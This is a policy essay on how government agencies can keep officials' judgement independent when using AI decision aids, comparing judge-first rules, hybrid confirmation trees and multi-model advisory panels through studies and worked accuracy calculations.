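If an expert's first estimate was 20% and the AI's was 40%, the expert's final answer would be close to 30%. The expert would then have crossed the 25% threshold without accepting the AI's figure. Rosbach and colleagues used that threshold because one kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert followed the AI from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side, and in 29 an expert followed it from the wrong side to the right one.

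Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, the weight given to the AI's answer rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Wrong reversals were no more frequent, but the estimates involved were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. In a benefits office with a target of 60 cases an hour, first judgements will probably count for less as the target gets tighter.

People are sometimes right to move towards the AI's estimate. The experts' average error fell when they had the AI's help, with or without the countdown. Averaging two imperfect estimates is often sensible, and a judge-first rule that prevented this would make some decisions worse.

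### When people refuse to change their minds

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found almost the opposite problem. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars to examine X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI was a real system the company was considering. Eleven radiologists saw its answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's answers.

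The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, equal to about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was right more often than they were, with 94% accuracy, so much of the advice they ignored was correct. Their final accuracy was 90%, against 91% for the radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start, but the study was too small to show whether this one-point difference was real.

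The two groups had similar totals but made different errors. On the clearest findings, the radiologists who judged first did slightly worse when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and slightly better when it was wrong (66% against 62%). Seeing the AI first mainly affected findings that were not urgent. When the AI flagged something critical to the animal's health, the two groups reported it about equally often. The researchers suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into critical findings, which is somewhat reassuring for officials who handle serious cases.

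Earlier experiments mostly found a small benefit from judging first. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's and then revised it. Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain as marginal, and an earlier study by Fogliato with a similar design found no difference between judging before and after seeing the algorithm's prediction.

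In a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and her co-authors, people picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and suggested a replacement. Agudo and colleagues report that when the AI was wrong, participants who had already given their own answer did better and followed the AI less than those who saw its answer at once, though some still followed it. The benefit lasted through to their final answers, which did not happen in the experiments modelled on RisCanvi.

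Some of the disagreement comes from comparing judgements made at different stages. The large effect in the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues is for judgements people made before they saw the AI's answer. Fogliato's accuracy figures are for final decisions, where every study that measured them found a smaller effect or none. How often the AI is right also matters, because judging first can only raise accuracy if people would otherwise have followed wrong advice, and it lowers accuracy if they then reject correct advice. Judging first therefore has more chance to help in an experiment where a third of the advice is wrong than with a system that is right 94% of the time.

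It is harder to explain why laypeople gave up correct first answers and radiologists kept wrong ones. Experience is one likely reason, since Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts with more years in the job relied less on the AI. The screens also differed. Fogliato's radiologists returned to their own diagnoses and could leave them unchanged, whereas participants in the other study started from the AI's answer. In both cases, many people may have stayed close to the answer already on the screen. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but an agency could easily compare the two screens before choosing one.

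The rule also affects how staff feel about the software. Radiologists who judged first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. Those who were reluctant to use it in future complained that it did not fit smoothly into their work. The researchers suggest that having to reopen a finished diagnosis may explain why the judge-first group was less satisfied. If an agency pays for an AI tool and then adds a judge-first rule, staff could end up barely looking at the tool's answers.

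### What a workable rule would require

Suppose Brandt's agency adopted the rule for Martin Keller's mobility claim. The software would hold back its recommendation and any risk score, summary or draft letter. Brandt would open the file and answer the legal question of whether Keller can walk 50 metres on most days. She would choose yes, no or unclear, and name the document that mattered most to her, such as the physiotherapist's report. The system would record the time and lock the entry so nobody could change it later to match the outcome.

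The recommendation would appear only then, beside her answer. Her answer would remain the default, unlike in the experiments modelled on RisCanvi. If she changed it, she would give a one-line reason and cite something in the file, for example "phone note, page 31: walks to the shop". If her only reason was that the software's recommendation was different, that would be a good cue to read page 31 properly and notice the words "on good days".

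Requiring a longer explanation could make officials more tempted to stick with a wrong first answer. The radiologists in Fogliato's study were already reluctant to change their answers, even without a form to fill in. The agency should also tell officials how often the recommendation is correct for the kind of claim they are looking at, so they don't have to guess how much weight to give it.

Hiding the AI's answer can be difficult. If high-risk claims go into a separate queue, Brandt knows a claim is high-risk before she opens the file. If the agency asks for her own opinion first only when the software recommends refusal, the request reveals the recommendation. With RisCanvi, the system would also have to hide old ratings, because staff reassess prisoners about every six months and the last rating, which is likely to be in the file, can anchor the next one. Even then, staff would form their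 first judgement after working through 43 factors that the tool's designers chose, so the tool would still influence that judgement.

The experiments also show that the AI's answer can still influence the final decision under a judge-first rule. A stricter procedure would never show the first official the AI's answer and would have someone else settle disagreements between the official and the AI, which is roughly what Agudo and colleagues recommend.

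### What it costs

Writing down a first judgement takes little time. Catalonia had 8,488 prisoners in December 2024. If validators spent two extra minutes recording their own rating at each of a prisoner's two yearly assessments, this would add about 570 hours a year, or a third of one full-time job. The staff could base their ratings on the interview and the information they have already gathered.

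Fogliato's radiologists also had to examine each X-ray whatever the order of the steps, and both groups took a little over three minutes per image on average. This result is only somewhat reassuring, because times varied a great deal between participants and there were only 19 of them.

Requiring staff to judge each claim before seeing the AI's answer takes much more time where they have been relying on the AI instead of reading the files. At one minute per claim, Brandt and her colleagues need about 1,700 hours a year to process 100,000 claims, which is one full-time job. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, judging every claim first would need about 33,000 hours, or 20 full-time staff. Most of that time is needed for people to decide claims at all, which the agency had been avoiding.

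The agency could apply the rule to a random tenth of claims, which would need about two extra staff. Random selection would not reveal the software's recommendation, but most claimants would see no benefit. The agency could instead select claims by features visible before the software runs, such as conflicting medical evidence. The extra work would then go to claims where an official's reading is most likely to matter, including Keller's.

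Requiring officials to judge first can also make their decisions less accurate. The food-stamp caseworkers in Los Angeles got 49% of the test questions right on their own. Under a judge-first rule, they would have started with a wrong answer about half the time, and if they were as stubborn as the radiologists, they would have kept most of those answers. The rule makes more sense where officials have information that the software lacks, as a prison psychologist may after an hour with a prisoner, than where they are looking up technical rules, which the software does more accurately.

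### How the first judgement becomes a token entry

If the agency introduced the rule without changing Brandt's target, she would still have a minute per claim. The quickest way to comply would be to enter "yes" for everyone, reveal the recommendation and change her answer whenever it differed. For her reasons, she would write only "see recommendation". The records would appear to show 60 independent judgements an hour, followed by thoughtful revisions. They would be worse than no records because an auditor or a court might believe them.

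She might not do this on purpose. After a few months, she would know what the software usually recommends for a bad back or a missing payslip, and could start entering that instead of her own view. This would be hard to detect, because her first answers would look sensible and agree with the AI's more and more often. Officials could also avoid making a judgement by choosing "unclear" if that has no consequences. Removing the option would not help, since some claims are unclear and officials would have to pretend otherwise.

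An official's form should start blank, because a default answer makes it even easier to submit the form without making a judgement. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists used a slider to estimate the likelihood of each finding. The slider started at 0%, and about three quarters of the recorded estimates were 0%. Most findings were absent, so many of these estimates were probably real judgements, but the researchers could not rule out that some radiologists had just left the slider where it was.

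The time stamps would reveal the most obvious cases, such as a judgement on a forty-page file four seconds after Brandt opened it, but would miss an official who opened the file, waited a few minutes and clicked "yes" without reading it. A supervisor could check a few entries each month to see whether the document the official cited supports her first answer, though this would use up some of the time the software saves. If managers also ranked staff by how often their first answers were right, officials would have a strong reason to find out the AI's answer before giving their own.

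## Separate human and AI judgements, with a second official for disagreements

Under a judge-first rule, Brandt still sees the software's recommendation eventually and has to decide how to respond to it. A hybrid confirmation tree removes that step. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and a second person decides only if they disagree. *Confirmation trees*, a 2023 conference paper, proposed the procedure to gain accuracy from software while keeping people in control.

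For Martin Keller's claim, Brandt would read the file and record whether he can walk 50 metres on most days. The software would give its own yes or no, which she would never see. If the two answers matched, that would be the decision. If they differed, a second official would answer the same question without seeing either answer, and that official's answer would be final. At least one official would therefore have reached the final decision without the software's influence.

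### What the reanalysis found

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence in *Beyond AI advice*. They used 10 existing datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, to calculate what this procedure would have decided. For each case, they paired people who had judged without AI help and compared the first person's answer with the AI's. Where the two answers differed, they used the second person's. They then compared the results with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice.

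The tree was more accurate on all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points when the data were pooled. The gain ranged from almost nothing for sorting beer reviews to nearly seven points for spotting fake hotel reviews. The tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, although the lowest rate is 20% in the supplementary figures.

This paper is a preprint, not a field trial. None of the participants worked in a confirmation tree, and the "second officials" did not know that they were settling disagreements. Most of the datasets involve skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfake videos, news headlines or online reviews. Some of the AI is also old, such as the ChatGPT 3.5 used to fact-check the headlines, which was scored as correct only 52% of the time.

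Only the rearrest data come close to government work. They are from a 2021 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and two co-authors, in which 271 members of the public read short profiles of offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania and predicted whether each would be rearrested within three years of release. The AI was right 67% of the time. The tree beat people who received AI advice by 5.83 points and used an average of 1.38 people per case. The people who received advice had made their own prediction first, so the tree's lead is over a judge-first rule. But the participants were not officials, and a short profile is much easier to read than Keller's forty pages.

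The tree did better because people tend to keep an answer they have already reached. Across the datasets, when the AI disagreed with someone and was right, that person switched to its answer only 34% of the time. The second person in the tree, who had no earlier answer and received no advice, reached the AI's answer in 71% of such cases.

Even when the AI's advice was explained, decisions made with it were usually still less accurate than the tree's. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with 16 kinds of explained advice, and the tree was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. All three involved the hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own were right 51% of the time, so people were almost guessing and their second opinion was not worth much.

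### How accurate the tree should be

Let *h* be the chance that an official is right and *a* the chance that the AI is right. Assume that both officials are equally good, that the question has only two answers, and that a mistake by one judge makes a mistake by another no more likely. The tree can then reach the right answer in three ways:

- The first official and the AI are both right, with probability *ha*.
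- The first official is right, the AI is wrong and the second official is right, with probability *h*²(1−*a*).
- The first official is wrong, the AI is right and the second official is right, with probability *h*(1−*h*)*a*.

The tree's accuracy is *ha* + *h*²(1−*a*) + *h*(1−*h*)*a*. The table shows what happens to 100 claims if officials are right 70% of the time (*h* = 0.7) and the AI 80% (*a* = 0.8).

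| First official | AI | Claims | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 9.8 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 16.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **82.6** |

The tree gets 82.6% of claims right, more than either the official or the AI alone. The official and the AI disagree on 14 + 24 = 38 of every 100 claims, so each claim takes 1.38 human judgements on average. Two officials with a third to break ties would need an average of 2.42 judgements per claim and get only 78.4% right.

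The formula is less favourable to the tree when the software is much more accurate than the staff. Even if the AI never made a mistake, the tree in this example would get only 91% of claims right, because both officials would be wrong on the other 9% and outvote it. The food-stamp caseworkers in Los Angeles scored 49% on their own. With software that is right 96% of the time, the formula gives a tree of such caseworkers about 72%. That figure is rough, because their test was multiple choice, but it is below the 76% they scored when they could see the software's suggestions.

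### When the AI is wrong

The tree's accuracy averages 82.6%, but it depends heavily on whether the AI is right. When the AI is right, the tree reaches the right answer 91% of the time, because only one of the two officials has to agree with it. When the AI is wrong, both officials have to be right, which happens 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), compared with 70% for one official working alone.

If the software wrongly recommends refusing Keller, he is therefore better off with Brandt alone, provided she reads the file. Most other claimants are better off with the tree. Average accuracy rises because the AI is right in 80 claims out of 100. The tree raises accuracy by 21 points in those claims and lowers it by 21 points in the other 20.

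The real data show the same pattern. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 17.19 points less accurate than people working alone and 11.89 points less accurate than people with AI advice. When the AI was right, the tree was 15.91 points more accurate than people alone and 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the tree was more accurate overall than either group.

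The second person also gave less protection against the AI's errors than the formula implies. When the first person correctly disagreed with the AI, the second person backed them only 47% of the time. When people received AI advice that contradicted their own correct answer, they kept their answer 80% of the time. Their reluctance to change their answers made them less accurate overall, but it helped when the AI was wrong.

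### Whether officials keep their agency

The tree protects one part of human agency, the official's own judgement, about as well as any procedure could, because the software's answer cannot anchor an official who never sees it. But it weakens the other part, her power to change the outcome. With an advisory system, Brandt can overrule the software herself. In the tree, her disagreement only sends the case to a second official, Keller, and if Keller sides with the software, the outcome is the same as if she had agreed with it.

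The procedure is a majority vote between the AI and two officials, in which the second official votes only if the first disagrees with the AI. Two officials who agree can outvote the AI, but its answer decides the claim whenever they differ, which in the example would happen on 42 claims out of 100. It is unclear how a court that followed the SCHUFA judgment would treat such a claim. The agency could point to an official who independently decided to refuse, and Keller could reply that another official had decided the opposite and the software settled it.

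Still, Brandt's power to overrule the software is worth little if she spends a minute reading each case and overrules one in a hundred. She may have more agency in a decision she shares but has thought about than in one she makes alone without thinking it through.

An agency that worries most about wrongful refusals could let the first official's "allow" stand and send her refusals to a colleague only when the software recommended allowing the claim. One official could then overrule a mistaken recommendation to refuse, and Keller's chance would go back up to 70%. But the agency would also mistakenly pay 30% of the claims that the software rightly recommends refusing, instead of 9%.

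The agency could also make the software less likely to recommend refusal. Many models produce a probability, and the agency chooses the threshold above which the software recommends refusal. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a companion preprint by much the same team, shows that moving this threshold lets the tree trade one kind of error for the other. If the agency set the threshold so high that the software never recommended refusal, a refusal would need two officials, which is a good safeguard but doesn't require AI.

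### When people and software make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that the official and the AI make unrelated mistakes, which is probably untrue in a benefits office. Both might rely on the same badly written phone note, and if the agency trained the model on past decisions, the model may have learned the officials' habits. Correlated errors like these can also arise between several AI systems.

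Suppose the official is still right on 70 claims out of 100 and the AI on 80, but both are wrong on 12 claims instead of 6. Nobody reviews those 12 claims, because the official and the AI agree on them. If the second official makes the same kinds of mistakes as the first, the tree's accuracy falls from 82.6% to about 79%, slightly below the AI alone. Disagreements also fall, from 38 to 26, so a manager would see fewer disputes and lower staffing costs, and could easily conclude that the system was working better.

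Agencies could find some of these by sending a random sample of agreed claims to a second official. Sampling one in twenty would add about three readings per 100 claims in the original example.

The companion preprint suggests this problem matters in practice. It tested the tree on six datasets, two of which overlap in subject with the rearrest and deepfake data above. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a three-person vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the software alone on all six datasets.

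In five of the six, people's answers resembled each other's more than they resembled the software's, which is necessary for the AI to add something new to the tree. The exception was predicting rearrest, where people agreed with the software slightly more than with each other. The software was a simple formula based on age and the number of previous crimes, and the 400 members of the public may have relied on much the same facts. An official who has met the person, or can phone the physiotherapist, is more likely to make different mistakes from the software.

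A more complicated formula might produce better decisions from the same judgements. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone* describes a method that weights human and machine answers by confidence, and reports that the combination can outperform either one alone, even where the machine outperforms the human. But a formula, rather than a second official, would then settle disagreements, and a machine's confident answer could outweigh an official's hesitant one.

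### Who should be the second official

The second official should usually be the more experienced one. Because the tree is a majority vote, its accuracy under the formula's assumptions is the same whichever official goes first, but the order changes how many claims the senior official has to read. Suppose a junior official is right 70% of the time, a senior official 90% and the AI 80%. The tree then gets about 90% of claims right in either order. The senior official reads every claim if she goes first but only 38 in 100 if she goes second, and the agency still gets almost exactly the accuracy she would have achieved by judging every claim herself.

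Berger and colleagues found a similar benefit in the five datasets that allowed the comparison. They sorted people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. For someone in the bottom third, the tree was 17 points more accurate than AI advice if the second person came from the top third, but one point less accurate if the second person was also from the bottom third. An agency that hands disputed claims to whoever is free could therefore get a slower system that is no more accurate.

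Senior staff may also find it easier to reject the software's answer. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports the results of GEMINI, a British study in which senior readers reviewed 1,345 cases that the AI had flagged. About 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading. The readers called back 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. They overruled the AI in the other 1,290 cases, though these counts do not show whether they were right to do so.

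Whether the second official knows the source of the first judgement also matters. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, with the first reader's marks on the images. The first reader was either a radiologist or an AI, and the second readers knew which in half of the cases. They corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. The odds that they overturned a wrong first opinion were about twice as high if it came from the AI.

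If an agency shows the second official an earlier answer, it should therefore say where the answer came from. But the tree's evidence comes from people who saw no earlier answer. On a yes-or-no question, telling the second official what Brandt decided also reveals what the software decided, since they must have disagreed. Even the label "disputed claim" might make her more cautious. The simplest solution is to mix disputed claims into her ordinary work so that she does not know which they are. Brandt's notes would reveal that a claim was disputed, so they would have to stay hidden until the decision was final.

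### What it costs

How many officials the tree adds or saves depends mostly on the procedure it replaces. At 20 minutes per file, Brandt's office would need 20 full-time officials under a judge-first rule, about 27 under the tree if disagreements arose on 38% of claims, and 47 if two officials voted and a third broke ties.

For each 100 claims, adding the AI and a second official to one careful official avoids 12.6 mistakes and takes 38 extra readings. That is about an hour of reading for each mistake avoided, which many agencies would consider worthwhile, at least before counting the price of the software. Compared with letting the software decide alone, this arrangement avoids only 2.6 mistakes and takes 138 readings, or nearly 18 hours for each mistake avoided. An agency that chose it over full automation would be doing so mainly to keep people involved in the decisions.

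The effect on efficiency looks better where two people already judge every case. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), two readers examine each mammogram, and disagreements go to arbitration. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested what would happen if an AI from Google replaced the second reader. Google employees were among the researchers. The study used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, and 22 NHS readers worked in pairs to arbitrate. None of the study's decisions affected the women's care.

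Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Total reading time still fell by an estimated 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Accuracy was no worse than with two human readers. The increase in arbitrations ranged from 22%, at the centre that already arbitrated every recommendation to call a woman back, to 142%, at the one that arbitrated only disagreements. An agency would need to know its own rules for arbitration before it could predict the workload.

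Some staff can end up with more work even when total hours fall. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, another NHS study, found that total reading time would fall by 32.1% while arbitration readings rose by 60.3%. Some services allow radiographers to do the first readings but not the arbitration, so the extra work could go to the people who are hardest to recruit.

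Human arbitrators also dismissed some cancers that the AI had flagged. Warren and colleagues counted 93 women with cancer whom the AI had flagged but the arbitrators decided not to call back. In 80 of them, the cancer was found only later, between screenings or at the next one. The arbitrators had reason to doubt the AI, since it had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases that the researchers could check. Arbitration also removed many false alarms, which is much of its purpose. These arbitrators worked in pairs and gave their views on the AI's assessment, so they were not the independent tie-breakers that the tree requires.

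### Decisions that are not yes or no

Whether Keller passes the mobility test is a yes-or-no question, but many government decisions are not. An official might choose fourteen hours of home care a week for a disabled claimant when the software recommends six. If the second official chooses twelve, no two answers match. One solution is to take the middle answer, twelve, which works like a majority vote for numbers. The agency would also have to decide how small a difference counts as agreement. A tolerance of one hour would avoid many second readings, but somebody would still have to choose between thirteen hours and fourteen.

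A second official may not settle a disagreement when there are more than two possible ratings. RisCanvi's full version has three, so the first official, the software and the second official could each give a different one. The agency could let the second official decide, but her rating would then match neither of the others. Berger and colleagues expect similar benefits for multiple-choice and open-ended problems in their companion preprint, but they do not test this.

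The official and the software can also reach the same result for incompatible reasons. Brandt might refuse Keller because a form is missing, while the software refuses him because it counts his walk to the shop against him. The tree would record agreement and close the case, although Keller could fix the first problem by sending in the form and would need to appeal against the second. For decisions that require reasons, the agency would have to compare the grounds as well as the answers, which takes longer and is harder to do while hiding the software's output from the official.

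The tree is even less useful when the AI writes summaries or drafts. A summary contains no verdict to compare with Brandt's, and if she reads it before judging, her judgement is no longer independent.

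## Several advisers instead of one

A diversity requirement gives the official more advice, from more than one source, so that no single answer settles the case. This is nearly the opposite of the hybrid confirmation tree, which hides the software's answer from officials. If one adviser misses the words "on good days" in Martin Keller's file, another may notice them. This only works if the advisers tend to miss different things, which is harder to arrange with AI than it sounds.

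### What a rule could demand

The simplest rule would make Laura Brandt's agency run each claim through several AI models and show her all the answers. A stricter rule would require models from different companies, which would also help the agency keep working if one company withdrew its system. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) are open to judges choosing their own AI tools, but similarly worry about one dominant product from a big technology company spreading throughout the judiciary.

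A rule could instead require advice from a human expert as well as the AI. In Keller's case this might be an occupational therapist, who could phone him and ask how often he has a good day. But the therapist is only a separate adviser if she hasn't asked the same chatbot. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* warns that officials may appear to agree only because they prompt chatbots in similar ways and get similar answers. Nobody would notice this by reviewing one official's work at a time.

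Disagreement can be just as misleading. In one of its small tests, AlgorithmWatch asked a chatbot whether the evidence favoured strong AI regulation. The chatbot said yes to an email from the office of a centre-left German politician who supported regulation, and no to one from the office of a centre-right politician who worried about it. Both emails had asked for an evidence-based answer. Two officials who got opposite answers this way would have learned very little about regulation, because the difference came from their own emails.

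The rule could also require a critic, either a person or an AI, assigned to argue against whatever the software recommends. If the software recommended refusing Keller, the critic would have to make the best case for paying him, probably starting with the physiotherapist's report.

### Multiple advocacy and devil's advocates

Governments organised disagreement among advisers long before they used AI. In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George made the case for "multiple advocacy" in American foreign policy. He worried that a president's advisers often settled their differences among themselves, or never argued for an unpopular option, so the president heard only one serious proposal. George wanted advocates of different options to argue in front of the president, who would then decide.

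George set three conditions: the advocates needed roughly equal access to information, expert staff and influence; the president or someone close to him had to oversee the debate; and there had to be enough time for it. George also wanted a "custodian" to strengthen the weaker side and bring in someone to argue for a neglected option. The custodian was not supposed to push their own policy.

Showing Brandt three AI answers would meet few of these conditions. The models would have equal information, but only because they would all use the same file. Nobody would be responsible for finding missing arguments, and Brandt has only a minute per claim. Multiple advocacy is much better suited to a few large decisions, such as whether to tighten the mobility test, than to 100,000 individual claims.

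Israel chose an arrangement that needed fewer resources after the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised its military intelligence service by attacking. Analysts had kept believing that Egypt was not ready for war and explained away the signs that it was. The service then set up a small unit, usually known as the devil's advocate, to challenge its own assessments. According to a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution by Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, the unit's staff were experienced officers whom other analysts respected. They wrote papers arguing against the prevailing view, including on dangers that almost nobody considered likely, and could send them directly to the head of military intelligence and other senior decision-makers.

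The unit still existed when Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 surprised the service again. An official dissenter therefore does not guarantee that an organisation will change its mind, though one failure is not enough to judge whether such a unit is useful, since it may have prevented others.

Experiments suggest that assigned dissent is less effective than sincere dissent. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups in which one member held a minority view with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters prompted more and better ideas. A year later Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two co-authors tested 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

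A critic who is only playing the part can still be better than none. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger and two co-authors, groups that used devil's advocacy made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with the process.

These experiments involved human critics. An AI that objected to every recommendation would be an even more obvious case of assigned dissent, and Brandt could soon learn to skip its objections. The AI might be more useful if the agency asked it for evidence instead of an argument, such as "physiotherapist's report, page 12: cannot walk 50 metres on most days". Brandt can check that in the report without wondering whether the objection is sincere.

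### How people respond to a panel of AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people respond to advice from several AIs at once. They recruited 348 members of the public through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. In the main study, 260 of them got advice from one, three or five AIs. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. For each one, they first gave their own answer, then saw each AI's prediction with a short explanation, and then made a final decision.

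The advisers were decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Each was right exactly 70% of the time. The language model GPT-4o wrote only the explanations. The study is therefore good evidence about how people react to a panel, but it cannot show how often several language models would agree.

Advice from three AIs instead of one improved accuracy slightly on two tasks. Final accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and the typical participant's accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task, which is the closest to government work. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any of the tasks.

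How much the advisers agreed had a larger effect. The table shows how often people advised by five AIs switched to the majority's answer when it contradicted their own.

| Task | All five agreed | One dissented | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

People often gave in to a unanimous panel of AIs even when their own first answer was right. When participants first answered a question about reoffending correctly but at least two of the three AIs got it wrong, they kept their answer 75% of the time if the third AI dissented, but only 42% of the time if all three agreed. For questions about income, the figures were 60% and 21%.

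A dissenting AI seems to ease the pressure to conform, but people were also more likely to ignore good advice when one AI dissented. When most of a panel of five AIs correctly predicted whether someone would reoffend, participants switched to the right answer 68% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 35% of the time if one AI dissented. The researchers did not assign dissent at random. The AIs presumably split more often on difficult cases, where people had good reason to hesitate, so the difficulty of the cases may explain some of the difference.

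When the panel of five AIs split three to two, advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and people became less confident in their predictions about income and reoffending. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and information overload. Some participants complained of confusion, but on average those with five AIs did not report significantly more than those with one.

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) found that a second opinion mostly made people more sceptical of the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. In the first experiment, 428 online workers decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of them. Those who also saw another worker's opinion followed the AI's wrong answers less often but rejected its right answers more often. Their accuracy was not significantly different, and they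 took longer if the second opinion often disagreed with the AI.

In a second experiment, with 516 people, some participants were told that the other opinion came from a different AI. The label made no significant difference. Second opinions did not raise accuracy in any of the four groups that received them, and in two of those groups accuracy was significantly lower than with the AI alone.

The quality of the second opinions partly explains this. The workers who agreed with the AI least did so on only 30% of the reviews. Since the AI was right on 75%, those workers could have been right on at most 55%. An agency that chose advisers because they often disagreed with its software could easily end up with bad ones.

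Letting people ask for a second opinion may work better. In a third experiment, with 336 people, simply having this option led to the same trade-off. But among participants who asked at least once, and whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance. These participants chose to ask, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

### Three advisers who are each right 70% of the time

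Suppose three advisers each get 70% of yes-or-no claims right, their mistakes are independent, and the agency goes with the majority. All three are right on 34.3% of claims (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and exactly two are right on 44.1% (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the majority is right on 78.4%. All three are wrong on 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). They therefore agree on 37% of claims (34.3% + 2.7%), and when they agree, they are wrong 7.3% of the time (2.7 ÷ 37).

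Now suppose that on half of all claims the advisers are either all right or all wrong. The same phone note might mislead all of them, for example. Each adviser is still right 70% of the time. But on that half three advisers are no better than one, so the majority is also right 70% of the time. On the other half the majority is still right 78.4% of the time, which makes 74.2% overall. The table shows the results for 2,000 claims.

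| | Independent mistakes | Common draw on half the claims |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 686 | 1,043 |
| Two right, one wrong | 882 | 441 |
| One right, two wrong | 378 | 189 |
| All three wrong | 54 | 327 |
| **Majority right** | **1,568 (78.4%)** | **1,484 (74.2%)** |
| **Unanimous panels that are wrong** | **54 of 740 (7.3%)** | **327 of 1,370 (23.9%)** |

A manager might not notice that accuracy had fallen by four points. The larger change is that the panel is now unanimous almost twice as often, and nearly one unanimous answer in four is wrong. The experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba suggests that Brandt would be least likely to resist in those cases.

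Sending only disputed claims to an official also works much less well with the common draw. When mistakes are independent, one adviser dissents on 378 of the majority's 432 errors, so an official would see 88% of them. With the common draw, she would see only 189 of 516, or 37%.

More advisers would not solve this. Five independent advisers would be right 83.7% of the time, but only 76.8% with the common draw, and no number of them could do better than 85%. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula. Let *p* be each adviser's chance of being right, *N* the number of advisers, and *ρ* the average correlation between any two of them, where 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means identical ones. The variance of the share of advisers who are right is:

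*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *N*

If *ρ* is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, and the majority becomes very reliable. Otherwise the variance levels off at *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ*. The common draw in the example gives a correlation of 0.5. By this measure, three such advisers are equivalent to one and a half independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two.

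### Do language models make the same mistakes?

A correlation of 0.5 is close to what researchers have measured. In the single-author preprint *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 current models from nine providers on a mix of general questions. Two models' errors were only slightly less correlated if the models came from different companies. The average correlation was 0.46 for models from different companies and 0.53 for models from the same company. On a harder set of questions, the averages were 0.38 and 0.40.

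Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in an earlier and larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. It covered over 350 models, which are now at least a year old. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Coming from the same company raised this rate by only about two percentage points, and by about seven on another leaderboard. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

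This makes it hard to put together a good panel, since an agency will want the best models. It is also a problem for an AI critic. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. The effect was sometimes especially large for models from the judge's own company.

The study closest to officials' work is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. On questions that models got wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote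 gave no way to identify which one.

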